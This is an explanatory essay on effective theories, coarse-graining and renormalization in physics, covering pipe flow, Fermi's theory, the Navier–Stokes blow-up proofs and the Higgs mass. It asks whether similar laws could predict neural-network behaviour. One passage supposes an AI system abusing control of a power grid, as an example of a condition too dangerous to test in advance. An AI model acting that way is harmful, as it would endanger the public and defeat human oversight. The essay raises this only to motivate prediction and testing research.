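# Effective theories and universality: predicting large-scale behaviour without knowing small-scale detail

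## Large-scale laws and small-scale detail

Physicists can often predict how a large system will behave while knowing almost nothing about its smallest parts. Water in a pipe is a plain case. Suppose an engineer has a straight round tube, 10 metres long and 1 centimetre wide inside, and the pressure at one end is 500 pascals higher than at the other (roughly the pressure under 5 centimetres of water). For smooth, steady flow, the amount of water that comes out follows from a law that Jean Poiseuille and Gotthilf Hagen found independently, by experiment, in the late 1830s:

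$$Q = \frac{\pi R^4 \,\Delta p}{8 \mu L}$$

Here $Q$ is the volume delivered per second, $R$ the inner radius, $\Delta p$ the pressure difference, $L$ the length, and $\mu$ the viscosity, which measures how strongly a fluid resists the sliding of its layers past one another. ISO's *Viscosity of water* (1998) gives the viscosity of water at 20 °C as 1.0016 millipascal-seconds, give or take 0.17%. The tube therefore delivers about 12 millilitres a second.

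The engineer needs the density to check whether Poiseuille's law applies, even though it does not appear in the formula. The Reynolds number is density times speed times width, divided by viscosity, and here it is about 1,550. Flow in a pipe stays smooth below a Reynolds number of roughly 2,000. Well above that, the flow becomes turbulent and the tube delivers less than the law predicts.

The tube holds some $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ molecules. The engineer doesn't know the position of any of them, and knowing would not help, whereas a 1% error in the radius changes the answer by 4%. George Stokes derived the law from the equations of fluid motion in 1845, decades before physicists agreed that molecules exist. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, treats this kind of success as needing explanation, since fluid mechanics works extremely well without including molecules.

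### Summaries that predict themselves

*Microscopic detail* means the values that describe a system's smallest parts, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas. A *macroscopic variable* is a quantity that summarises many parts at once. Pressure is a good first example because a few lines of arithmetic connect it to the molecules.

Put $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a box of volume $V$. A molecule that flies at a wall with speed $v_x$ and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of $2mv_x$. If the box is $\ell$ long, the molecule hits that wall again after a time $2\ell/v_x$, so its average push is $mv_x^2/\ell$. Add the pushes of all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall. In a gas at rest no direction is special, so the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average squared speed $\langle c^2 \rangle$, and

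$$p = \frac{N m \langle c^2 \rangle}{3V}$$

Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases*, remarks on how little is needed to derive this result. The derivation assumes that molecular impacts produce the pressure, and it does not require calculating the distribution of speeds.

*Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer, broader variables. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, describes it as a many-to-one map, in which a vast number of molecular arrangements correspond to one pressure. The pressure is also very steady, because chance variation in an average over $N$ independent molecules shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. A litre of room air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so the variation is a few parts in a trillion.

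Averaging does not always work this well. Franklin and Robertson (2022), in their review of Batterman's book *A Middle Way*, discuss a material made of conducting and insulating patches. Its behaviour depends on whether the conducting patches touch as well as on the percentage of conductor, so a coarse-graining that keeps only the percentage loses information needed to predict large-scale behaviour.

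A summary can also be accurate now and useless for predicting what comes next. A *closed description* is a set of macroscopic variables whose future depends only on their own present values, up to a stated error. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, uses the example of a gas in an insulated cylinder with a piston: collisions push on the piston, and pushing the piston in slowly raises the average energy of the molecules. Let the gas be argon, and let a piston of area $A$ creep inwards at a fixed speed $u$. Then

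$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -Au, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{5}{3}\,\frac{pAu}{V}$$

Everything on the right-hand side is a fixed number, the pressure or the volume, so pressure and volume together form a closed description. Pressure alone does not, because two samples at the same pressure but different volumes respond differently to the same movement of the piston. Robertson uses the same form of test, under which a variable $y$ evolves independently of the underlying detail $x$ if the equation for its rate of change contains $y$ but not $x$.

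The stated error is needed because some arrangements of molecules break the rule. If the molecules near the piston all happened to fly away from it, the pressure on it would drop for a moment, even if the equations predicted no drop. Robertson calls such exceptions "deviant microstates". Because of them, closure in a real system is usually approximate and often holds only for a limited time. A convenient set of variables may also fail to be closed, because coarse-graining may discard information that affects the dynamics.

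The idea also applies beyond gases. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use a computer program as their main example. When a script runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the states of individual electrons in the transistors. They also connect closure with control. People can warm a glass of water without being able to steer a chosen molecule in it, and when a description is closed, a coarse intervention like warming is enough to produce a predictable large-scale result.

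### Three claims of independence from detail

"The details don't matter" can mean several things, and people often run them together.

Predicting large-scale behaviour without knowing small-scale detail can mean that the details of one system are unknown but fixed, so their combined effect can be measured once and the number reused. This is the *measure-once* claim. Viscosity is the standard example. Engineers can use a laboratory measurement of water's viscosity for pipes that the laboratory never tested, without computing it from the forces between molecules. Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, points out that the equations of fluid flow need only a few such values from the molecular level, while the form of the equations stays the same.

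It can also mean that systems with different details behave alike, which is the *shared-behaviour* claim. Water and oil obey the same flow equations with different viscosities. A much more surprising example is universality, the closely matching behaviour of fluids and magnets near certain phase transitions.

The *insensitivity* claim is different again: changing the details of one system leaves its behaviour unchanged. Robertson's example is a kettle. Exchange two of the water molecules and nothing happens at the scale of the kettle. More generally, let $A$ be the fact that the water boils, $B$ the fact that its temperature is 100 °C, and $b$ the exact motion of all its molecules. The motion certainly matters, since faster molecules make boiling more likely. Once the temperature is given, though, the rest of the detail adds almost nothing:

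$$P(A \mid B \text{ and } b) \approx P(A \mid B)$$

The molecules affect the boiling only through the temperature. Woodward calls this relation conditional irrelevance and defines it by interventions instead of probabilities. The small-scale detail is conditionally irrelevant if, with the macroscopic variable held fixed, varying the detail in any way compatible with that variable's value does not change the outcome.

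None of these claims guarantees the others. The measure-once claim can hold without insensitivity. Once a locksmith has worked out a lock's combination, it will open the lock for years, but it will fail if a single disc is altered. Insensitivity can also hold without shared behaviour. Water's viscosity stays the same while its molecules constantly rearrange, but oil has a different viscosity.

To illustrate the converse, Woodward imagines that everyday psychology, which explains actions by beliefs and desires, holds for both human brains and silicon Martian brains, but only when each is wired in exactly the right way. Two very different systems would then share a pattern, but the slightest change to either would destroy it. Woodward has the impression that physicists mostly reserve "universality" for agreement between systems that differ in kind, but often assume that each system is also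 insensitive to its own details. That assumption is usually safe in physics but needs checking in other fields.

Whether small-scale detail matters depends on what one wants to predict. Woodward notes that the classical theory of dilute gases accounts for a wide range of their behaviour but fails for specific heats (the energy it takes to warm a gas by one degree), where quantum mechanics is needed.

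### Neural networks in these terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word, through a long chain of simple operations. The weights set how strongly one quantity in the chain affects another. Large language models have billions of weights, and a training procedure called gradient descent sets their values.

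Training requires a collection of examples and a *loss*, the average prediction error over those examples. The learning rule, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it, is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ records how the loss would change if each weight rose a little, and the rule moves every weight the opposite way.

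A toy network with one weight illustrates gradient descent. Its output is $\theta x$, and its only training example is the input 2 with the correct answer 6, so the squared-error loss is $(2\theta - 6)^2$. At $\theta = 1$, the loss is 16 and the gradient is $-16$. A step of size 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, where the loss is zero. Real training repeats this process for billions of weights at once, usually with a small batch of examples at each step.

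The starting weights are random, and the order of the training examples usually is too. A *seed* is the random number that fixes one or both. Two runs with identical code and data but different seeds generally end with different weights.

The weights are the network's microscopic detail. Anyone with access to the network can read all of them, which is not true of molecular positions. Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight and every update during learning. They think the obstacle is complexity, because so many quantities interact in nonlinear ways. Rosas and colleagues draw a similar lesson from deep learning, that even a full description of the parts and their interactions may not reveal what happens at larger scales. Although the engineer can do without the molecular positions, a researcher who has all of a network's weights usually cannot tell from them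 what the network will do.

Several quantities are candidates for macroscopic variables: the loss, the score on a test of mathematics or coding, and the rate of some behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request or states something false when it has the information to get it right. Each summarises the network but may not belong to a closed description. For example, if a network's loss is 5 units higher than its twin's on one prediction in 10,000 and the same on the rest, its average loss is only 0.0005 higher. Two networks can therefore have almost the same loss and still differ in a rare but important behaviour.

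A *behaviour-level law* would predict what a trained network does from a few macroscopic variables, without using its particular weights. Simon and colleagues compare regularities that researchers have already found in training to the laws of Boyle and Poiseuille, treating them all as simple empirical laws. The regularities they list in this comparison mostly concern quantities such as loss rather than particular behaviours.

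The evidence needed for a behaviour-level law depends on which kind of independence from small-scale detail the law relies on. To support insensitivity, researchers would retrain a network with new seeds and check that the rate of the behaviour stays the same. To support shared behaviour, they would compare networks with different designs and training data. To support the measure-once claim, they would need only one network, but they would have to fit a few constants in some situations and check that these predict what the network does in others. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda with a stricter goal, which is to guarantee when one may ignore fine-grained fluctuations inside a network, or failing that, to provide a diagnostic for it.

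The question is pressing for AI because some conditions are too dangerous to test beforehand. Nobody can safely find out whether a system would abuse control of a power grid by giving it control, since a bad result would itself be the disaster. A simulated grid helps only to the extent that the system behaves the same way in the simulation. Predictions for such conditions have to rest partly on something other than direct tests. One possibility is a law established where testing is safe, provided there is some reason to believe that it still holds where testing is unsafe. The same proviso applies even to the pipe. Water at 80 °C has little more than a third of the viscosity it has at 20 °C. For the same tube and pressure, using the lower value in Poiseuille's law gives a Reynolds number of about 12,000, far into the turbulent range, so the law that held for cold water fails for hot water.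 Engineers can predict that failure because others have already measured hot water and turbulent flow.

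## Effective theories and separated scales

Nothing in Poiseuille's law shows that it will fail in the hot pipe. But for many *effective theories*, physicists can estimate the error at a given scale before anyone tests the theory there. An effective theory describes one range of scales, and finer detail enters it only through a few measured constants. The estimate relies on a *separation of scales*, a wide gap between the scale of the details and the scale of interest, which limits how much the details can affect the predictions.

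### Building a theory term by term

Manohar's *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018) illustrates the method with a cluster of electric charges seen from a distance. Suppose the cluster is 1 millimetre across, and an observer 10 centimetres away wants to predict the electric potential, which determines how much energy a charge has at each point.

The observer starts by choosing variables that suit that distance, namely the distance $r$ from the cluster and the direction, and leaves out the positions of the individual charges. Next comes a list of every term that the laws of electrostatics allow in the empty space around the cluster:

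$$V = \frac{1}{r}\left[c_0 + c_1\,\frac{a}{r} + c_2\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $a$ is the size of the cluster. The coefficient $c_0$ is its total charge, $c_1$ describes any imbalance between its two sides, and the later coefficients describe finer features. All except $c_0$ vary with direction. Symmetries eliminate some terms. For instance, if the cluster looks the same after reflection through its centre, every odd-numbered term vanishes.

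Because $a/r$ is 0.01, each term is about 100 times smaller than the one before, and the observer can keep only the terms needed for the accuracy required. The total charge alone gives the potential to about 1%, and adding $c_1$ improves that to about one part in 10,000. The terms up to $c_n$ contain $(n+1)^2$ constants to measure, so four measurements fix the total charge and $c_1$. The observer can then predict the potential at any other point at least as far away, without knowing how the charges are arranged inside the cluster.

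Particle physicists follow the same steps with energies instead of distances. Probing a shorter distance takes a higher energy, so the small parameter becomes $E/\Lambda$, where $E$ is the energy of interest and $\Lambda$ is the energy at which the omitted physics appears. Ordering terms by their power of $E/\Lambda$ is called *power counting*. If a calculation keeps terms up to order $n$, its error is of order $(E/\Lambda)^{n+1}$. Higher accuracy requires more measured constants, but any given accuracy requires only a finite number. Once those are measured, the theory predicts every other quantity it covers. Manohar contrasts this with an older model of particles built from quarks, which gives the particles' properties to within about 25% but cannot be improved systematically.

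All of this requires a gap between scales, which Kaplan (1995), in *Effective Field Theories*, considers typical of problems in physics but not of those in biology. The error estimate also assumes that the unknown coefficients are of order one, or at least not enormous, which is usually a good guess but not guaranteed.

### The blue sky and the hydrogen atom

Kaplan uses the method to explain why the sky is blue. A photon of visible light carries 2 or 3 electronvolts (eV), while exciting an atom takes roughly 10 eV, so the photon doesn't have enough energy to change the atom's internal state. Its wavelength is also thousands of times the width of the atom, too long to resolve the atom's internal structure. The effective theory therefore needs to include only light and a neutral, featureless object of radius $r_0$.

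Because the atom has no net charge, the symmetries of electromagnetism let light act on it only through the electric and magnetic fields. Scattering takes one photon in and sends one out, so the simplest allowed term contains the field twice. Each field brings a factor of the photon energy $E$, which makes the amplitude of the scattered light proportional to $E^2$. The chance of scattering goes as the square of the amplitude, and so as $E^4$. Physicists express that chance as a target area $\sigma$, and in units where length is the inverse of energy, only one power of $r_0$ turns $E^4$ into an area:

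$$\sigma \propto E^4 r_0^6$$

Blue light with a wavelength of 450 nanometres has 1.44 times the photon energy of red light at 650 nanometres, so air scatters it about 4.4 times as strongly. Kaplan derives this fourth-power law without solving the equations of any atom. Using power counting, Kaplan also estimates that the first omitted terms are about $E/\Delta E$ times the size of the leading term, where $E$ is the photon energy and $\Delta E$ is the energy needed to excite the atom. The law should therefore hold fairly well for blue light but not far into the ultraviolet.

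The hydrogen atom raises a different puzzle. The energy that binds its electron to its proton is, to a good approximation,

$$E_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 m_e \approx 13.6 \text{ eV}$$

where $m_e$ is the electron's mass, about 511,000 eV in energy units, and $\alpha \approx 1/137$ is the coupling of electromagnetism. (A *coupling* is a number that sets the strength of an interaction in a theory.) Nature also contains the bottom quark, which is about 10,000 times heavier than the electron. The squared ratio of the two masses is $10^8$, and Kaplan asks why the binding energy could not contain some function of that number, which might be huge or tiny. Effective theory gives the answer

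$$E_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 m_e\left[1 + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{m_e^2}{m_b^2}\right)\right]$$

so the bottom quark shifts the binding energy by only about one part in $10^8$.

The bottom quark also has a much larger effect, through the value of $\alpha$. In quantum theory, short-lived pairs of particles and antiparticles partly screen every electric charge, and higher-energy probes get further inside this screen. At about 100 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the mass of a proton), $\alpha$ is close to 1/128, and the bottom quark accounts for part of the increase from the low-energy value. Using 1/128 in the formula for hydrogen would give a binding energy 15% too high. Atomic physicists avoid this problem by measuring $\alpha$ at low energy, which gives a value that already includes the quark's contribution.

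Manohar illustrates the same point with bridge design. If the strong force's coupling is fixed at high energy, the proton's mass varies as the 2/27 power of the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Doubling the top quark's mass would then make protons, and therefore steel, about 5% heavier. A designer who started from high-energy constants would need to know about top quarks, but can avoid this by weighing a piece of steel. Under the measure-once claim, then, the details drop out provided that the constants are measured at the scale where the theory will be used.

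Which details are negligible also depends on the quantity being calculated. The weak interaction, the force behind some forms of radioactivity, changes hydrogen's energy levels by about $10^{-13}$ eV and can be left out of almost every calculation. But it is the leading cause of a slight difference between atoms and their mirror images, because electromagnetism and the strong force work the same way when left and right are swapped. Manohar concludes that no rule for ranking the corrections works in every case.

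### Matching and decoupling

When physicists know the finer theory, they can calculate the constants of the effective one instead of measuring them. They work out the same process in both theories and choose the constants that make the results agree, a procedure called *matching*. Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak interaction illustrates this.

A muon is a heavier relative of the electron, with a mass of 0.106 GeV, and it decays into an electron and two neutrinos. In Fermi's theory all four particles meet at a single point, with a strength $G_F$. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, the muon emits a W boson, which then turns into two of the other particles. The W has a mass $M$ of 80.4 GeV. If it carries momentum $q$ and couples with strength $g$, its contribution is proportional to

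$$\frac{g^2}{M^2 - q^2} = \frac{g^2}{M^2}\left(1 + \frac{q^2}{M^2} + \frac{q^4}{M^4} + \dots\right)$$

Matching sets $G_F$ equal to $g^2/M^2$, apart from a numerical factor. Fermi's theory omits every term after the 1. In muon decay, $q$ is at most about the mass of the muon, so the relative error is about $(0.106/80.4)^2$, or 1.7 parts in a million. The full calculation for the muon's lifetime gives three-fifths of that. The best measurement of the lifetime is accurate to about one part in a million, so the omission has only just begun to matter.

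Physicists used Fermi's theory for decades without knowing about the W. The muon's lifetime fixes $G_F$, and the theory then predicts the energies and spins of the emitted electrons with no other adjustable constants. Sometimes matching is too hard even when the finer theory is known. Manohar's example is the scattering of pions, the lightest particles that feel the strong force. Physicists calculated it in 1966, before anyone had written down the theory of quarks, and they still usually take the constants of the effective theory of pions from experiment.

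Fermi's theory also shows roughly where it must fail. The target area for neutrino scattering grows without limit as $G_F^2$ times the square of the energy, so at high enough energies the theory predicts probabilities greater than one. This happens somewhere near 293 GeV, where the expansion parameter $G_Fp^2$ reaches 1, with $p$ the momentum involved. The W boson appears at a much lower energy, 80 GeV. $G_F$ depends on $g^2/M^2$ and $g$ is fairly small, so estimating the W's mass from $G_F$ alone gives too high a value. The energy at which a theory becomes inconsistent is therefore an upper limit on its range, and the theory may fail well below it.

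In both hydrogen and the muon, a heavy particle has two kinds of effect at low energy. It changes the values of constants that experimenters measure anyway, and it adds corrections that shrink as powers of $E/M$. Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that this holds for a broad class of quantum field theories. Their *decoupling theorem* has conditions:

- The energies of interest must lie far below the heavy particle's mass.
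- The full theory, and the theory left after removing the heavy particle, must both be renormalizable, which means that a finite number of measured constants is enough to make all their predictions finite.
- Making the particle heavier must not also make its interactions stronger.

The top quark doesn't meet the last condition. It gets its mass by coupling to the Higgs field, so a heavier top would couple to it more strongly. Removing the top would also leave the bottom quark without the partner that the symmetry of the weak interaction requires. As a result, some of the top's effects grow with the square of its mass. One of them changes a measured ratio of weak-interaction strengths by about 1%, which helped physicists estimate the top's mass before experimenters at Fermilab discovered the quark in 1995.

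Where decoupling does hold, it can also leave physicists with an excellent low-energy theory and almost no evidence of what it omits. Kaplan imagines a world in which the W and Z bosons had masses of $10^{16}$ GeV. Neutrons would live for more than $10^{30}$ years, there would be no radioactivity, and nobody would have guessed that neutrinos exist.

### Fluids as an effective theory

Fluid mechanics follows the same pattern. In a gas, the short scale is the *mean free path*, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. In ordinary air it is about 68 nanometres. Dividing the mean free path by the size of the flow gives the *Knudsen number*, the small parameter of the theory.

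Neighbouring parts of a fluid push and drag on one another, and the theory expresses this stress as a series in velocity gradients, the rates at which velocity changes from place to place. The lowest term is the pressure. The next is proportional to the velocity gradient, and for an incompressible fluid (one whose density stays constant) rotational symmetry allows it only one constant, the viscosity. Keeping these two terms gives the Navier–Stokes equations, from which Poiseuille's law follows. Keeping only the pressure gives the Euler equations. Each further gradient multiplies the size of a term by roughly the Knudsen number.

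For air in a tube 1 centimetre wide, that factor is about 7 in a million. *Learning a generalized Navier-Stokes model beyond the continuum regime* (2026) puts the limit of accuracy for the Navier–Stokes equations at a Knudsen number of about 0.01, which for air means features about 7 micrometres across. For smaller features, physicists can use the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many molecules have each position and velocity. A single average Knudsen number for the whole flow can mislead because, as *Multiscale Kinetic Methods for Nonequilibrium Flow and Transport* (2026) points out, one flow can contain regions where the fluid description works and others where it fails.

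Physicists trust these equations mostly because they agree with experiment. For a thin gas, mathematicians have now derived them from colliding particles, as David Hilbert asked in the sixth of his 1900 problems. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, start with $N$ hard spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ that move and bounce in a box according to Newton's laws. They first make the spheres smaller and more numerous while holding $N\varepsilon^2$ fixed, which keeps the collision rate constant. In that limit, the statistics of the spheres obey the Boltzmann equation. They then let the collision rate grow, so that the Knudsen number falls towards zero, and obtain the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations and an equation for heat. A different starting state leads to the Euler equations for a compressible gas.

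The main difficulty was extending the derivation to longer times. Boltzmann's equation treats two molecules that are about to collide as statistically independent, but collisions create correlations, which molecules still have if they meet again. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that the equation holds for a short time. Deng and colleagues extended the proof to cover any period over which the equation has a well-behaved solution, by showing that complicated histories of repeated collisions are too improbable to matter. *On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026), a tribute to Deng, explains the argument. Deng won a Fields Medal in 2026 for his work on this and related problems.

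The theorem derives fluid behaviour from atoms only for a rarefied gas, because with $N\varepsilon^2$ fixed, the total volume of the spheres shrinks to zero along with $\varepsilon$. It does not cover water, whose molecules are always in contact. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that such a rescaled gas is not a true fluid, and that Hilbert's problem remains open for denser matter. The objection fairly describes what remains to be done, though Deng and colleagues specify the dilute setting themselves.

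The theorem also gives no error estimate for a real room. If the two limits are taken together, the collision rate has to stay well below $\sqrt{\log|\log\varepsilon|}$, up to an unspecified constant. For spheres a ten-billionth as wide as the box, that expression is about 1.8. For air molecules, a box of that relative size would be 3 or 4 metres wide, and a molecule crossing it would collide tens of millions of times. The proof shows the equations are correct in the limit, but the evidence that they are accurate for real air is still experimental.

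### When the fluid equations blow up

Deng and colleagues also assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution for the whole period they consider. Two proofs from 2026 show that the Navier–Stokes equations do not always have such a solution.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof, found by the company's AI agents, that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. Mathematicians call this a *blow-up*, or singularity. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming narrower and faster. The acceleration, pressure and viscous terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to drive the motion remains smooth.

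That left open whether a fluid could do the same with nothing pushing it. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that it can. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines their strategy. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller sizes, then used rigorous estimates to turn it into an exact one. Both this proof and OpenAI's have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

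No real fluid reaches infinite speed. As the vortex shrinks towards zero size, the mean free path does not, so the Knudsen number rises without limit. The terms omitted from the Navier–Stokes equations then become as large as the terms included, and the solution no longer describes the fluid.

In practice, other approximations fail before the continuum approximation does. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (Duraiswami, 2026) gives order-of-magnitude estimates for the vortex in OpenAI's proof, starting from a swirl of 1 metre per second at a radius of 1 centimetre. The speed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the radius. In water, the pressure at the centre has dropped by one atmosphere once the core's radius shrinks to about 1 millimetre or slightly less, and vapour bubbles form. In air, the swirl reaches the speed of sound at a radius of about 30 micrometres, where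 treating air as incompressible no longer works. The Knudsen number is only about 0.002 at that radius, and it reaches 0.01 at 7 micrometres.

Duraiswami's figures suggest that one would not yet need to track each particle individually after such a breakdown, contrary to OpenAI's announcement. Equations for compressible flow would still describe the air at 30 micrometres, and the Boltzmann equation could take over at smaller sizes.

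The blow-up also gives less information about the missing physics than the breakdown of Fermi's theory does. Because $G_F$ is the inverse of an energy squared, it gives a rough upper limit on the energy at which new physics must appear. The incompressible Navier–Stokes equations contain only a density and a viscosity, and no combination of those two is a length, so although the equations can become singular, they contain no information about the size of a molecule. Finding where they stop applying requires other facts, such as the mean free path, the speed of sound or the pressure at which water boils.

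The proofs change little for engineers. Tao (2026) noted on 3 September, before either proof appeared, that people who simulate fluids already know from experience what their methods can and cannot do, and that a blow-up would not radically change how they model weather or climate. Duraiswami found no evidence that the mechanism in OpenAI's proof could arise in a flow that anyone computes or builds.

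### The Higgs mass and the cosmological constant

In the examples so far, heavy particles either change a constant that experimenters measure anyway or add a small correction. But two constants are hard to understand because their measured values are so much smaller than power counting suggests. These are the mass of the Higgs boson and the *cosmological constant*, the energy density of empty space. Kaplan classes both as *relevant* terms, whose effects grow as the energy falls.

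Take a heavy particle of mass $M$ that interacts with the Higgs boson with a coupling $g$. It changes the square of the Higgs mass by roughly

$$\delta m_H^2 \sim \frac{g^2}{16\pi^2}\,M^2$$

Suppose $M$ is $10^{16}$ GeV, where many theorists expect the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces to merge, and $g$ is 1. The change is then about $6 \times 10^{29}$ GeV², while the square of the measured Higgs mass, 125 GeV, is about 16,000 GeV². Something else would have to cancel the change to about one part in $10^{25}$. The electron's mass doesn't have this problem because a massless electron would have an extra symmetry, which forces every correction to be proportional to the small mass the electron already has.

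The cosmological constant is a worse problem because it arises even with known particles. A standard estimate of the electron's contribution alone is more than $10^{30}$ times the value astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe. If the estimate includes energies up to the scale where gravity becomes a strong quantum force, it is about $10^{120}$ times the inferred value.

Neither problem spoils the effective theory's predictions, since physicists put in the measured values. But in both cases, the guess that coefficients will be of order one in units of the omitted scale fails. Physicists call a constant *natural* if it needs no delicate cancellation, and they disagree about how much weight naturalness deserves.

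Many physicists have treated an unnatural constant as a clue that new physics is near. Supersymmetry, for example, gives every known particle a partner whose contribution to the Higgs mass largely cancels its own, provided the partners are not too heavy. Similar reasoning worked in 1974, when Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee argued that a charm quark of about 1.5 GeV was needed to explain why the mass difference between two particles was as small as experiments had found. Experimenters discovered the quark later that year at about that mass. But experiments at the Large Hadron Collider have not found the partners that supersymmetry predicts. For the cosmological constant, the new physics would have to appear at around a thousandth of an electronvolt, a range that experiments have explored thoroughly.

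Others appeal to observer selection. Steven Weinberg argued in 1987 that if the cosmological constant varies across a much larger universe, observers will exist only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the value they inferred for the constant was within Weinberg's limit. Nobody knows whether the constant varies, or how often each value would occur, which weakens the argument.

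One can also deny that there is a problem by appealing to Manohar's rule that a low-energy theory should use constants measured at low energy, and that the high-energy ones are no more fundamental. The cancellation then appears only when someone tries to calculate the Higgs mass from high-energy constants. Defenders of naturalness reply that a deeper theory might calculate it that way. If heavy particles that couple to the Higgs exist, the $M^2$ in the formula comes from their physical masses, not from the method of calculation, so the deeper theory would have to explain the cancellation.

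A more radical proposal is that the scales are not separate. In 1999 Andrew Cohen, Kaplan and Ann Nelson pointed out that ordinary quantum field theory counts states with so much energy in a region that the region would collapse into a black hole. They suggested that, once gravity matters, the size of the region limits how high in energy the theory can go. For a region as large as the visible universe, this limit gives an estimated energy of empty space close to the measured value. But power counting assumes that short and long distances are independent, and under this proposal they are not.

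## How renormalization sorts details that matter from details that do not

Kaplan's word "relevant" comes from *renormalization*, tracking how a theory's constants change as one describes the system in less and less detail. Some constants shrink towards zero and others grow, so the calculation shows which small-scale details still matter at large scales. Physicists developed the method for particles and magnets, but a familiar theorem about averages works the same way and needs much less algebra.

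### The central limit theorem in miniature

The central limit theorem concerns sums of many independent copies of a random quantity. If one copy has a finite variance, the sum has a distribution close to the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, almost regardless of how a single copy behaves. To treat this as renormalization, add the copies in pairs and divide each sum by $\sqrt{2}$:

$$X' = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

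The addition is a coarse-graining, because one number replaces two. The division is a rescaling, which restores the original spread so that the new quantity can be compared with the old one. We then repeat the step with two copies of $X'$, and so on. After ten rounds, one number summarises 1,024 copies of the original quantity.

*Cumulants* are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is (for a variance of 1, it equals the skewness), and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. The cumulants of independent quantities add, and multiplying a quantity by $c$ multiplies its $k$-th cumulant $\kappa_k$ by $c^k$. One round therefore gives

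$$\kappa_k' = \frac{2\,\kappa_k}{(\sqrt{2})^k} = 2^{\,1-k/2}\,\kappa_k$$

| Cumulant | Factor in each round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 times larger |
| Variance | 1 | Unchanged |
| Third (skewness) | 0.71 | 32 times smaller |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1,024 times smaller |

If buses arrive at random, the waiting time, measured in units of its average and with that average subtracted, has a variance of 1, a third cumulant of 2 and a fourth of 6. A coin toss that counts as $+1$ or $-1$ has a variance of 1, a third cumulant of 0 and a fourth of $-2$. After ten rounds, the third and fourth cumulants are about 0.06 and 0.006 for the waiting time, and 0 and about $-0.002$ for the coin. The two distributions, which at first shared only their mean and variance, are now almost the same.

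Every cumulant of a Gaussian beyond the second is zero, so each round leaves a Gaussian with mean zero unchanged. It is a *fixed point*, which in physics means a theory that coarse-graining and rescaling do not change. The mean has to be exactly zero, because a mean of 0.01 would grow to 0.32 after ten rounds and to about 10 after twenty.

If the variance is infinite, the copies approach a different fixed point. If a laser pointer 1 metre from a very long straight wall is turned to a random angle facing the wall, the position of its spot follows a *Cauchy distribution*, which has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. Adding two copies and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ makes this distribution 1.41 times wider in every round, so it never settles. Dividing the sum by 2 instead leaves the distribution unchanged.

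Both cases follow from one line of algebra. A distribution's Fourier transform $\varphi(t)$ turns the addition of independent quantities into multiplication. For the family $\varphi(t) = e^{-|t|^\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 0 and at most 2,

$$\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{t}{2^{1/\alpha}}\right)\right]^2 = \varphi(t)$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the Gaussian, with division by $\sqrt{2}$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the Cauchy distribution, with division by 2. For $\alpha$ below 2, the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. A starting distribution with such tails approaches the fixed point with the same $\alpha$.

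A single laser spot has about a 6% chance of landing more than 10 metres from the centre. The average position of 1,024 spots has exactly the same chance of being that far off, so collecting more data does not make the average more accurate.

### The Ising model and block spins

The form of the central limit theorem given above assumes that the copies are independent, but neighbouring atoms in a magnet are correlated. This hardly matters if the correlations are short-range, because large enough blocks of atoms are then nearly independent. The theorem fails when correlations extend across the whole system. Lesne, in *Regularization, renormalization, and renormalization groups* (2008), describes such critical behaviour as a departure from the theorem's conditions.

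Physicists usually study this with the *Ising model*, a simplified magnet. Each site of a regular lattice holds a *spin* $\sigma$, which points up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, writes the energy of an arrangement of spins as

$$E = -J\sum_{\langle ij \rangle} \sigma_i\sigma_j - h\sum_i \sigma_i$$

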